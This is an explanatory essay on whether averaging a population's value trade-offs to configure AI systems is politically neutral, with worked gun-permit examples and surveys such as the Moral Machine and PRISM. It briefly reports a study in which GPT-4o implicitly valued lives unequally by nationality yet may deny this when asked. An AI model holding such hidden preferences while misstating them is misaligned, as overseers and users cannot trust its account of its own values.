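# Whether Averaging a Population's Value Trade-offs Is Politically Neutral

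## Exchange rates, averages and the meanings of neutrality

In the study of values, an exchange rate is how much of one good a person would give up for one unit of another. Someone who pays 10 dollars to save half an hour on the way to work values an hour at 20 dollars or more. Everyone has such rates, though mostly without having put numbers on them. They also apply to weightier trade-offs, such as safety against convenience, privacy against security, and clean air against income. People differ by degrees on most of these trade-offs, but on a few, such as those in gun control and abortion, large groups in a society hold opposed and settled views, so a difference in rates there is a political difference.

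Artificial intelligence has made the subject practical because systems that make or recommend decisions trade some goods against others, and someone has to answer for the exchange rates, or value trade-offs, they use. One proposal for setting these rates without taking sides is to measure the rates a population uses, average them, and fit the system to the result. This is appealing because no programmer's opinion then counts for more than anyone else's. Whether the result is neutral is harder to say, because there are several kinds of average and several kinds of neutrality.

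### Why a list of values is not enough

Suppose a designer gives a system a list of values that includes human life, personal liberty, fairness and a healthy environment. Hardly anyone in any party would remove one. But when two of them conflict, the list doesn't specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. Ranking the values doesn't solve this. If life always comes before liberty, then the smallest reduction in anyone's risk of death justifies any restriction on any number of people, and almost nobody lives or votes that way.

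*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving slower uses less energy and pollutes less, which benefits almost everyone except the occupants, who benefit from going faster. A study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the vehicle. Any speed the car travels at implies an exchange rate between the occupants' time and other people's air quality, even if no engineer wrote that rate down.

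Language models have implied rates too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured some of them. They showed a model pairs of outcomes, each of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in a given country, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome (a number for how strongly the model's choices favour it), and for each good they then fitted a curve:

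$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the quantity, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are constants specific to each good. The exchange rate between two goods is the quantity of one that has the same utility as a given quantity of the other. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the exchange rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

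One can doubt how much a figure like that means. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot decline to compare lives, so the format will produce a rate of some kind whether or not the model has anything worth calling a value. The rate also need not be a single number. Setting the utilities of goods $i$ and $j$ equal gives

$$\ln N_j = \frac{a_i \ln N_i + b_i - b_j}{a_j}$$

and only when $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the same does the ratio of $N_j$ to $N_i$ stay fixed as the quantities grow. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to stay out of the business of setting rates. Nobody at OpenAI, presumably, decided on ten to one. A developer who leaves the rates alone gets whatever rates training happens to produce.

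There is a separate argument for replacing many private rates with one common rate. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman make it in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015), using the environment as their example. Most people agree that burning gasoline and filling landfills with trash are both bad, but that doesn't settle how many bags of trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline. A woman might easily be able to cut her trash but not do so because she worries more about gasoline, while a man might easily be able to cut his gasoline but not do so because he worries more about trash. Both may prefer a world in which each makes the easy cut, and an agreed rate would probably lead them to it. For some pairs of activities, the rate can be found scientifically. If the only harm from both is carbon dioxide, the rate is the ratio of their emissions. For most pairs, Conitzer and colleagues find it hard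 to imagine an objectively correct rate, and they want one based at least partly on the public's preferences. In the simplest method they consider, each voter reports a number and society adopts the median, partly because this limits any single voter's influence.

In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) suggested applying the idea to machines that make moral decisions. One person's judgements may imply that a 20-year-old's life is worth 1.5 times a 50-year-old's, and another's that it is worth 1.1 times as much. An AI that has to choose between the two lives needs a single ratio, which someone has to derive from both judgements. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the pooled preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public. They expect such an assembly to be less biased and less polarised by design,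 which is close to a claim of neutrality.

Conitzer and colleagues begin with things that everyone counts as bad, such as landfill waste, so people disagree only about the exchange rate between them. On contested political issues, however, some people deny that one of the things being compared is a cost at all, and others deny that it should be weighed against anything.

### Three averages of the same hundred answers

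A law that makes people wait for a gun permit, for example, deprives each applicant of time, a freedom and perhaps a means of self-defence, but it may also prevent some deaths. How many deaths a given delay prevents is an empirical question, but evidence alone cannot settle the exchange rate, which is how many people the state may delay in order to prevent one death.

In an invented example, a hundred people answer that second question, and sixty say 1,000,000 while forty say 1,000. The sixty would accept almost any waiting period that works at all, but the forty would accept one only if it prevented at least one death for every thousand people delayed. Real answers would be far more scattered, but using two groups makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

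The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the reported numbers divided by how many there are, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say "mean" without a qualifier:

$$\frac{60 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 40 \times 1{,}000}{100} = 600{,}400$$

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With a hundred answers, it is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. The forty low answers fill the first forty places, so the 50th and 51st are both 1,000,000, and so is the median.

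The *geometric mean* is the average of the logarithms of the numbers, converted back to a number. In base ten the logarithm of 1,000,000 is 6 and that of 1,000 is 3, which gives

$$\frac{60 \times 6 + 40 \times 3}{100} = 4.8, \qquad 10^{4.8} \approx 63{,}100$$

So the same answers from the same people yield a rate of 1,000,000, 600,400 or about 63,100, and the largest is about sixteen times the smallest. To see how this difference affects decisions, suppose a system applies its rate to three bills, approving a waiting period whenever the number of people delayed for each death prevented is no higher than that rate.

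| Rule | Rate | Bill A: 50,000 delayed per death prevented | Bill B: 200,000 | Bill C: 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| Arithmetic mean | 600,400 | approve | approve | reject |
| Geometric mean | about 63,100 | approve | reject | reject |

The sixty would approve all three bills and the forty would reject all three. On bills B and C, the formula therefore determines which group's position the system adopts, yet an engineer might choose a formula quickly, without thinking that the choice affects gun policy.

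The argument also holds if the supporters of delay are the smaller camp. If sixty people say 1,000 and forty say 1,000,000, the median drops to 1,000, the arithmetic mean to 400,600 and the geometric mean to about 15,800.

### What "neutral" can mean

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state can or should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and they have found that "neutral" has several meanings. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) sorts these meanings by whether they apply to the state's intentions, the policy it adopts, or the policy's expected effects. The scheme applies fairly easily to AI. The developer has intentions, the system's exchange rates are the policy, and the effects fall on people who hold one view or the other.

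*Neutrality of aim* concerns intentions. On Patten's definition, a state breaches it by adopting a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. An AI developer is neutral in this sense if it does not intend to favour a side. Suppose one developer settles on the median before seeing any answers, because it is simple to explain, while another works out all three figures first and picks the median because he likes waiting periods. Only the first is neutral in aim, but their systems are identical, so inspecting them cannot reveal the difference. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, count it against intent as a test that no outsider can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent.

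Patten makes a different objection, that requiring only neutral intentions permits too much. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official purely because they think citizens will then respect the state more, and they take no view on whether the religion is true. The policy plainly favours that religion, even though the legislators' aim favours none.

*Neutrality of effect* requires that the result not advantage one political position over another. This is a much more demanding standard, and for a yes-or-no question it is hard to see how any rate could meet it, since Bill B either passes or fails and one camp gets its way. Choosing a rate between the two camps doesn't solve the problem, because moderate views, as Fisher and colleagues point out, are themselves a political position. In the invented population, none of the hundred people holds the position given by the geometric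 mean. Declining to act doesn't help much either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality of effect also depends on what the effects are compared with. Patten speaks of unequal effects relative to an appropriate baseline, and in the gun case possible baselines include the law as it stands and no law at all. A system that keeps an existing waiting period changes nothing relative to the first baseline but burdens gun buyers relative to the second.

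A method has *procedural neutrality* if it treats all persons and all positions alike, whatever result it gives. Taking the median of the hundred answers looks procedurally neutral because each person counts once and nobody throws out an answer for being too high or too low. The forty may hate the result and still have no complaint about the count. Philosophers have also used "procedure" to mean the reasons behind a policy, which Patten calls its justification. Procedural neutrality also differs from the neutrality of treatment that Patten defends, which requires a policy to give rival views equivalent help or hindrance, because a fair count can produce a policy that hinders only one side.

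In practice, something can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another, as defenders of neutrality have long known. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls claimed that his theory of justice was neutral in aim but conceded that it was not neutral in procedure or effect. The case for averaging a population's trade-offs, by contrast, is strongest on procedure, and whether anything about aim or effect follows from that is an open question.

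Voting theorists use the word in yet another sense, which causes confusion because the same researchers often work on AI. A voting rule satisfies *neutrality* if it treats all options alike, so that swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps them in the outcome and changes nothing else. It satisfies the companion condition, *anonymity*, if it treats all voters alike, so that it makes no difference who cast which ballot. Both are properties of a formula, and a mathematician can prove them without knowing what the options are.

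The technical sense doesn't settle whether a rule is majoritarian, meaning that it gives the larger group its way because it is larger. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) proves that one rule, built on Bayesian statistics, satisfies anonymity and neutrality but fails the majority criterion, which requires an option to win if more than half the voters rank it first. Ordinary majority voting between two options satisfies all three. If the hundred hold ordinary votes on bills A, B and C, the forty lose every time, even though the rule is neutral by the voting theorist's definition. A report that an AI's aggregation rule (the fixed method for turning many people's rates into one) "satisfies neutrality" may therefore be true but have no bearing on whether the system leans towards one side on guns.

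### Three decisions that come first

In the gun example, somebody had to choose the hundred people, the question and the formula. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. *Standing* is who or what belongs to the group whose values count, such as whether the hundred people represent all residents, citizens or adults only. *Measurement* is the procedure for obtaining values from each member, such as asking people for a number or inferring one from what they do. *Aggregation* is the way of combining the individual values into one set for the whole group, and it is the step that produced three different rates above. The decisions come in that order because nobody can question a population before choosing it, or combine answers before collecting them. If the purpose is to build an AI, the next steps are to train the model on the combined answer and test what the training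 did.

Baum argues that the designers cannot hand these decisions over to the system and let it work out for itself who should count and how. A process of collective choice can consider questions about its own membership and rules, but how it does so depends on how someone first set it up. He gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to let them have it. The gun example has the same problem. Suppose the hundred people vote on which average to use, and each backs the one closest to his or her own answer. The median wins, with sixty votes to forty for the geometric mean. But deciding by majority vote was already a choice of aggregation rule, and that choice gave the decision to the sixty. An earlier vote on whether to hold this one would also need a rule for counting the votes.

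I would be a mistake to take more from this argument than it gives.

It establishes that people have to make some decisions before any averaging, but not that all such decisions are equally partisan. Baum, who weighs several reasons for using society's views, allows that doing so can reduce how far designers impose their own. A developer who fixes the population, the question and the formula before seeing any answers, on grounds that both camps could accept, has imposed less than one who types in a number. How much less depends on how far the final rate moves when each decision is made differently. In the gun example, changing only the aggregation formula can move the rate from 63,100 to 1,000,000, with the same hundred people answering the same question.

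## Choosing whose trade-offs to count

The hundred people in the gun-permit example came from nowhere in particular. Suppose a developer recruits a different hundred, and this time 45 of them would let the state delay 1,000,000 people to prevent one death, while 55 would allow only 1,000. The question and the formulas stay as they were. The arithmetic mean becomes

$$\frac{45 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 55 \times 1{,}000}{100} = 450{,}550$$

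The average logarithm is $(45 \times 6 + 55 \times 3)/100 = 4.35$, so the geometric mean is $10^{4.35}$, or about 22,400. The median is now 1,000 because most of the answers are low. The table applies the new rates to the same three bills, which delay 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 people for each death prevented.

| Rule | Rate with 60 high, 40 low | Bills approved | Rate with 45 high, 55 low | Bills approved |
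|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | A, B and C | 1,000 | none |
| Arithmetic mean | 600,400 | A and B | 450,550 | A and B |
| Geometric mean | about 63,100 | A | about 22,400 | none |

The arithmetic mean falls by the same amount, 9,990, each time someone with a low answer replaces someone with a high one. The geometric mean falls by the same percentage each time, a little under 7%, so fifteen replacements lower it by about 65%. The median does not change during the first nine replacements. It is still 1,000,000 with 51 high answers, then drops to 500,500 (halfway between the two answers) with 50 and to 1,000 with 49.

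People often recommend the median because a few extreme answers cannot move it far. That is true here too. In the first sample, the median would have been the same if the forty had said 1 instead of 1,000. But when there is a gap between two groups of answers, the median is very sensitive to how many people are on each side. If answers bunched in the middle, as they may for bags of trash against gallons of gasoline, the next person in order would give nearly the same number, and the median would change gradually, like the means. One would expect gaps on contested issues, so a small change in the population can move the median most on those issues.

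Luck alone can cause such a change. If 52% of a large population give the high answer, a random sample of 100 will have a majority of low answers about three times in ten, and a random sample of 1,000 about one time in ten. A bigger random sample reduces that risk, but it doesn't correct for sampling the wrong population.

### Citizens, users, paid raters or everyone alive

According to Baum, one reason to consult a population is the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. By that standard, a country's citizens are a natural choice for a question like gun permits, because they live under the law. A census also records their ages and sexes, so a researcher can check whether a sample matches the population on those traits. But the law also affects foreign residents, who usually cannot vote, and people with felony convictions, whom some democracies bar from voting.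 And if a company offers a chatbot in a hundred countries, it is not obvious which country's citizens should set the chatbot's value trade-offs.

A product's users are easier to reach and have a direct stake in how it behaves, but they have no particular claim to speak for other people it affects. Baum points out that if a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its occupants, everyone else affected by its pollution has no say. Users can also be unrepresentative. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they quickly taught it obscenity. A hunting app and a hospital's scheduling system would presumably learn very different trade-off rates for gun permits from their users.

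Paid raters, whom companies hire to compare a model's outputs, are available on demand, and a company can ask them who they are. But being paid to answer gives nobody a special right to set exchange rates for others, so the case for using raters depends on how well they stand in for some other population. (Mazeika and colleagues went a step further and simulated the members of their citizens' assembly.)

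If a system will affect everyone, everyone alive has the best claim to be counted. That population is also the hardest to sample, and choosing it doesn't settle how to weight people's answers. Suppose one country has 900 people who all answer 1,000, and nine other countries have 10 people each who all answer 1,000,000. The median is 1,000 if each person counts once, but 1,000,000 if each country counts once.

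Attempts to count everyone's values rarely include children. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that leaving them out could skew the result on issues where the young think differently, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. He thinks the omission may not matter greatly if parents are counted, because parents invest heavily in their children. Future generations are in a worse position because they cannot answer, and studies of how people value time typically find that people give less weight to future events than to present ones. A developer could appoint someone to answer for future people, but the answers would still come from someone alive today.

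With abortion, choosing the population raises the contested question of whether a fetus is a person. Someone who believes it is may say that every survey on abortion leaves out those with the most at stake, while someone who doesn't will say that nobody is missing. Leaving fetuses out does not by itself endorse the second view, since newborn babies can't answer surveys either, and the adults who do answer give babies' lives great weight. But a developer who appointed a proxy for fetuses would be siding with the first view, and one who appointed proxies for future generations but not for fetuses would need to justify the difference.

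### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to ask the whole world about moral trade-offs, a website that collected answers from June 2016 to December 2017. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups, each of one to five characters, it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one entirely random and two on each of six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, the number of characters, and humans against pets. The software also varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether some of the characters were passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions.

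For each contrast, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest of the nine preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, the last with a gap of 49 percentage points. These figures show which side people favour and how consistently, but they are not exchange rates, because they don't give the number of elderly people whose deaths would be as bad as one child's.

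The visitors were self-selected. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave details about themselves, 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and college-educated. Visitors could play as often as they liked, so pooling all the decisions gave more weight to people who played more, although using only each person's first completed session left the direction and order of the effects unchanged. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the country with the most had over 4,000 times as much weight in the global pool as the country with the fewest.

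Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. But they add that the 2.3 million people in the sample are arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. If so, the sample represents the first users of driverless cars fairly well, even though it represents the world's citizens poorly.

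When Awad and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their answers, three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster of Latin America, France and some places with French influence

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern countries also cared much less than the others about putting humans before pets, and had a strong preference for sparing women and the physically fit. Only two preferences were about equally strong everywhere, a weak one for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

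These differences matter for anyone who wants one global setting. A car that followed the world average would favour the young more than one tuned to Eastern answers and less than one tuned to Southern answers. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving said that rules should prohibit this kind of distinction.

Even so, the experiment probably understates how much the choice of population matters on contested issues. Awad and colleagues divided their respondents by age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these divisions produced groups with opposite preferences. Conservatives and progressives both preferred to spare the young, for instance, and so did religious and non-religious people. A different mix of respondents would therefore have changed the strength of a preference without reversing it. In the gun-permit example, the two camps want opposite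 things, so the mix determines which camp wins. A question can also have practical relevance in one population and little in another. Great Britain banned most private handguns in 1997, so British respondents would be judging waiting periods for a permit that hardly anyone there can get.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) built a voting system from the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the experiment's website. It averaged their preference vectors, which list the weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray objected that the website made people choose one group or the other. They argue that this format created the apparent preference for unequal treatment, and when they revised it, many people preferred to treat the groups equally. A better sample would not have revealed this,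 because everyone in it would have faced the same two options.

Researchers still use the 2018 averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on 10,000 similar dilemmas and measured how far each model's pattern of choices was from the human average on the website. A model does well on this test if its choices are close to the average of those people's answers from 2016 and 2017. The respondents were self-selected and largely young, male and college-educated.

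### Who answered for language models

More recent projects have recruited people to judge language models directly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) complain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that much of the existing feedback comes from small or biased samples of crowdworkers or people in technology. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and had them talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 country studies and set quotas so that each region of the world would have a similar number of participants. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

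How the models ranked depended on who took part. One model fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants from Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. The topics people raised also varied by region, and participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses for another. They drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to make better choices for the whole sample than representative groups of the same size, but worse ones for non-white participants. A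 plausible reason is that most of the sample was white, so the ratings of 100 white people reflected the majority's preferences more accurately. If so, a developer who chose the group by average satisfaction would have chosen the all-white one.

No choice satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the first four they saw.

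OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English, which rules out many people in Mexico, Chile or Japan and probably favours the better educated. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement introduced selection bias and that the sample was small relative to the world's population.

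OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. But that figure is an average over prompts that OpenAI selected, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. For its proposed changes, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. This is a sensible way to avoid imposing one group's views on another, but it leaves OpenAI to decide what its models do where the public is split.

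### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Survey researchers have a standard remedy for a lopsided sample. They sort respondents into groups whose true share of the population they know, usually from a census, and count each person for more or less than one until every group has its proper share. The result is

$$\bar{x} = \sum_g W_g\,\bar{x}_g$$

where $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $\bar{x}_g$ is the average answer among the members of that group who took part. For a median, the researcher lets each answer take up more or less room in the sorted list.

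Suppose that half of all adults are women, and that 70% of women and 40% of men give the high answer on gun permits. Then 55% of all adults give it, and the median is 1,000,000. Now suppose that 1,000 people answer on a website and 270 of them are women, about the same proportion as in the Moral Machine. If they answer like other women and men, 189 women and 292 men give the high answer. Those 481 people are less than half of the sample, so the median is 1,000. Reweighting counts each woman about 1.85 times and each man about 0.68 times, which restores the 55% and returns the median to 1,000,000.

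But suppose the women who visit the website are less supportive of waiting periods than other women, and only half of them give the high answer. Reweighting then yields a high-answer share of 45%, and the median stays at 1,000. The weights correct the proportion of women in the sample but don't make those women representative of women in general. The researcher can look up $W_g$ but has to assume that $\bar{x}_g$ is accurate for the whole group.

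Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match a large government survey by sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is good evidence that those four characteristics did not distort the American results much. It is less informative about whether people who play a game about fatal car crashes differ from Americans who match them on those characteristics but don't play. They also could not adjust for politics or religion, because only those four characteristics appeared in both datasets.

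On gun policy, the sample's political makeup would probably affect the average a great deal. A researcher can weight the sample by party or gun ownership if reliable figures exist for the whole population. But choosing to match the population's share of gun owners, and not its share of people who have lost a relative to gun violence, could itself favour one camp.

Reweighting also cannot represent groups that are missing from the sample. It cannot recover the views of people who read no English from a sample in which everyone reads it, or the views of children from a sample of adults. If a group has only one member in the sample, the researcher can weight that person's answer to stand for thousands, but the estimate for the group still rests on one person. Even when reweighting works well, it only moves the sample closer to a population that somebody has already chosen.

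### Manipulating the population

A developer may choose a population because it will give a particular answer, and other people may try to change the population for the same reason. Baum (2024) surveys the ways of doing this in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes a society's combined values in a way the person taking it wants.

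Designers can get the result they want most crudely by counting only people who agree with them. A less obvious way is available because several populations are ethically defensible. Designers can work out what result each would give, choose the population that suits them, and offer its defence as their reason. In the gun-permit example, if citizens split 60 to 40 and users split 45 to 55, a developer who uses the median can get either result and have a respectable argument for it. Choosing a population this way would breach neutrality of aim. Baum points to a parallel in American politics, where the parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia have coincided with their interests.

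After the designers have set the rules for whose trade-offs count, other people can still change who meets them. Baum's examples from human politics include violence to keep Black Americans from voting, telling opponents the wrong day for an election, and forced sterilisation. If AI systems ever count as members of the population, someone could also outvote everyone else by copying them.

Baum's most extreme example is killing. If a system follows the values of everyone alive, a faction could kill all who disagree with it, leaving the system to follow the faction's values. Baum imagines one country building a very powerful AI that follows the values of all living people, and a rival country killing the first country's inhabitants so that the AI will follow the rival's values. This scenario is arguably remote. Baum says that few systems of this kind exist and that researchers are their main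 users, and he expects the general prohibition on murder to discourage such killing. But past killings affect any count made today. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they would be a much larger share of humanity, perhaps a large majority in the Americas, and that a combined view might put more weight on future generations and the non-human world.

Manipulation in Baum's sense can also be good. The campaign for women's suffrage changed the counted population in a way its supporters wanted, and few people now regret it. A developer needs a standard for who ought to count to distinguish such a case from voter suppression, and that standard cannot come from the count itself. Killing people doesn't even violate a rule that counts all living adults, since the dead no longer qualify. The objection to killing has to come from the law or from an ethical theory that does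 not depend on the count.

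## Measuring trade-offs from surveys and behaviour

Unlike the hundred people in the gun-permit example, most real people don't have a number ready, so a developer who has chosen a population still has to work out its exchange rates. The developer can ask people for their rates, or infer them from choices between pairs of options or from how people behave when their own money and safety are at stake. These methods can give different rates for the same person.

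### Asking for a number and asking for choices

Health researchers often ask people for their trade-off rates directly. In a *person trade-off*, they ask how many people a treatment must cure of one condition to do as much good as curing 100 people of another. Someone who says that 1,000 cures of chronic pain would match 100 cures of paraplegia values one cure of paraplegia as much as ten cures of chronic pain. A *time trade-off* asks how many years in good health would be as good as a longer life with the condition. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) point out in *Trading people versus trading time* that the two methods yield different values, though both are meant to measure how bad a condition is. One explanation they set out to test is that a question about groups of patients makes respondents consider fairness between people.

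Many respondents find it hard to name the number of people that would make two programmes equally valuable. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* therefore began with a choice between two programmes that each helped 100 people, then used follow-up choices to approach the number. It also gave different respondents the tasks in opposite orders, because the starting point can bias the answer.

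Other researchers never ask for a number at all. They show people many pairs of options that differ in several features, and fit a statistical model to the choices. A common one is

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_F \beta_F (A_F - B_F)$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the person chooses option A, $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the amounts of feature $F$ in the two options, and $\beta_F$ is the weight the person gives that feature. The exchange rate between two features is the ratio of their weights. Suppose someone chooses which patients should get a kidney, and the fitted weights are 0.6 for each dependent child and 0.1 for each year of life gained. Their choices then imply that one child counts as much as six years, though they never stated that ratio and may not be aware of it.

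### The value of a statistical life

Behaviour can supply a rate without any survey. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay, the implied rate is

$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10{,}000{,}000 \text{ per life}$$

Suppose 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year for taking on an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Together they would earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It describes small risks, not the price at which a worker would agree to die. The U.S. Coast Guard tells its economists that a value of $13.2 million means people would pay something like $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death.

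Governments use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), effective since March 2026, is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The 56% increase comes entirely from adjusting for prices and real incomes under a method the department adopted in 2013. The adjustment would have been the same whether or not Americans had come to care more about safety in those years.

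Income matters because two workers may be equally keen to stay alive, while $1,000 pays a month's rent for one and a weekend away for the other. The one who needs the rent will take the risk for less money, and may take it for even less if rents rise. Safety regulations also remove some dangerous jobs from the market, and unemployment benefits make it easier to turn one down. The calculation assumes that workers know the risks and could work elsewhere. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission attributes the variation in estimates largely to income, the type of risk and the labour market.

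Suppose the poorer half of a population has an implied rate of $4 million per life saved, the richer half has one of $16 million, and the government applies the average of $10 million to everyone. It then requires a safety feature that costs each person $700 and removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, because that works out to $7 million per life saved, which is below the average. The rich benefit, since they would have paid up to $1,600 for that protection. The poor would have paid only $400, so they must spend $300 more than the feature is worth to them. If someone else covers the cost, however, the poor benefit from the single figure, because they get protection that their own rate would not have justified.

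The government could use each group's own rate instead, but then it would spend four times as much to save a rich person's life as a poor person's. Voters who want the state to respect what people would choose to buy will prefer separate rates, while those who want it to value all lives equally will prefer the average. Measuring the rates more accurately would not settle their disagreement.

American agencies have had the same kind of argument over age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for anyone under 18, to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one figure for all ages. In its notice, the commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys and that the doubling could look like a way to inflate the benefits of regulation. It also cited the outcry in 2003 when the Environmental Protection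 Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules. According to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, it had previously valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million. Critics said the new value was effectively zero, and the agency replied that declining to name a figure did not mean ignoring people's health. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that the Clean Air Act tells the agency to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the figure had less legal force than the headlines suggested. Still, both sides clearly saw using or omitting a dollar value as a political act.

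For contested issues, behaviour has a further weakness. Someone who buys a gun reveals something about how he weighs his own safety, money and enjoyment, but almost nothing about how many other people's purchases he would let the state delay to prevent one death, so a developer has to ask him.

### Answers that change

A stated choice is more useful if the person would make it again next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people repeat their choices by asking them which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session among dozens of others. People hardly ever changed their answers on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on the three controversial pairs they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time.

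The samples were small, with 30 people in one study and 82 in the other. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more conflicting considerations. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

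People were least consistent on the questions that divided them. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for gun control, because few participants can have spent much time comparing kidney patients, whereas a lifelong gun owner has probably held the same position for years. But even he may never have considered how many people the state can justifiably delay to prevent one death, so the number he gives could vary even if his position on gun control doesn't.

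A natural hope is that such changes cancel out across a population. Suppose that on any given day 15% of each camp in the gun-permit example give the other camp's answer. The expected share of high answers falls from 60% to

$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.57$$

The median is still 1,000,000, but the arithmetic mean drops to about 570,000 and the geometric mean to about 51,300. When both sides are equally inconsistent, the majority shrinks but on average does not reverse. If a fifth of the sixty switch and no one else does, 48 high answers remain and the median falls to 1,000.

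There is some evidence that inconsistency can be lopsided in this way. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers are *non-attitudes*, given by people who have no opinion but answer anyway, and that people construct many others on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

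The "Hello" case is extreme, and the researchers decided which answers reflected no opinion, partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have one. Some raters may simply have been careless. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces a better model. Filtering still matters for neutrality, because a developer who removed unreliable raters only to clean up the data would have made the pooled standard on harm stricter.

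Measuring how much a person's answers change doesn't settle which answer to use. The later answer seems better if she reconsidered, but it is worse if she was tired, and her choices alone rarely show which happened.

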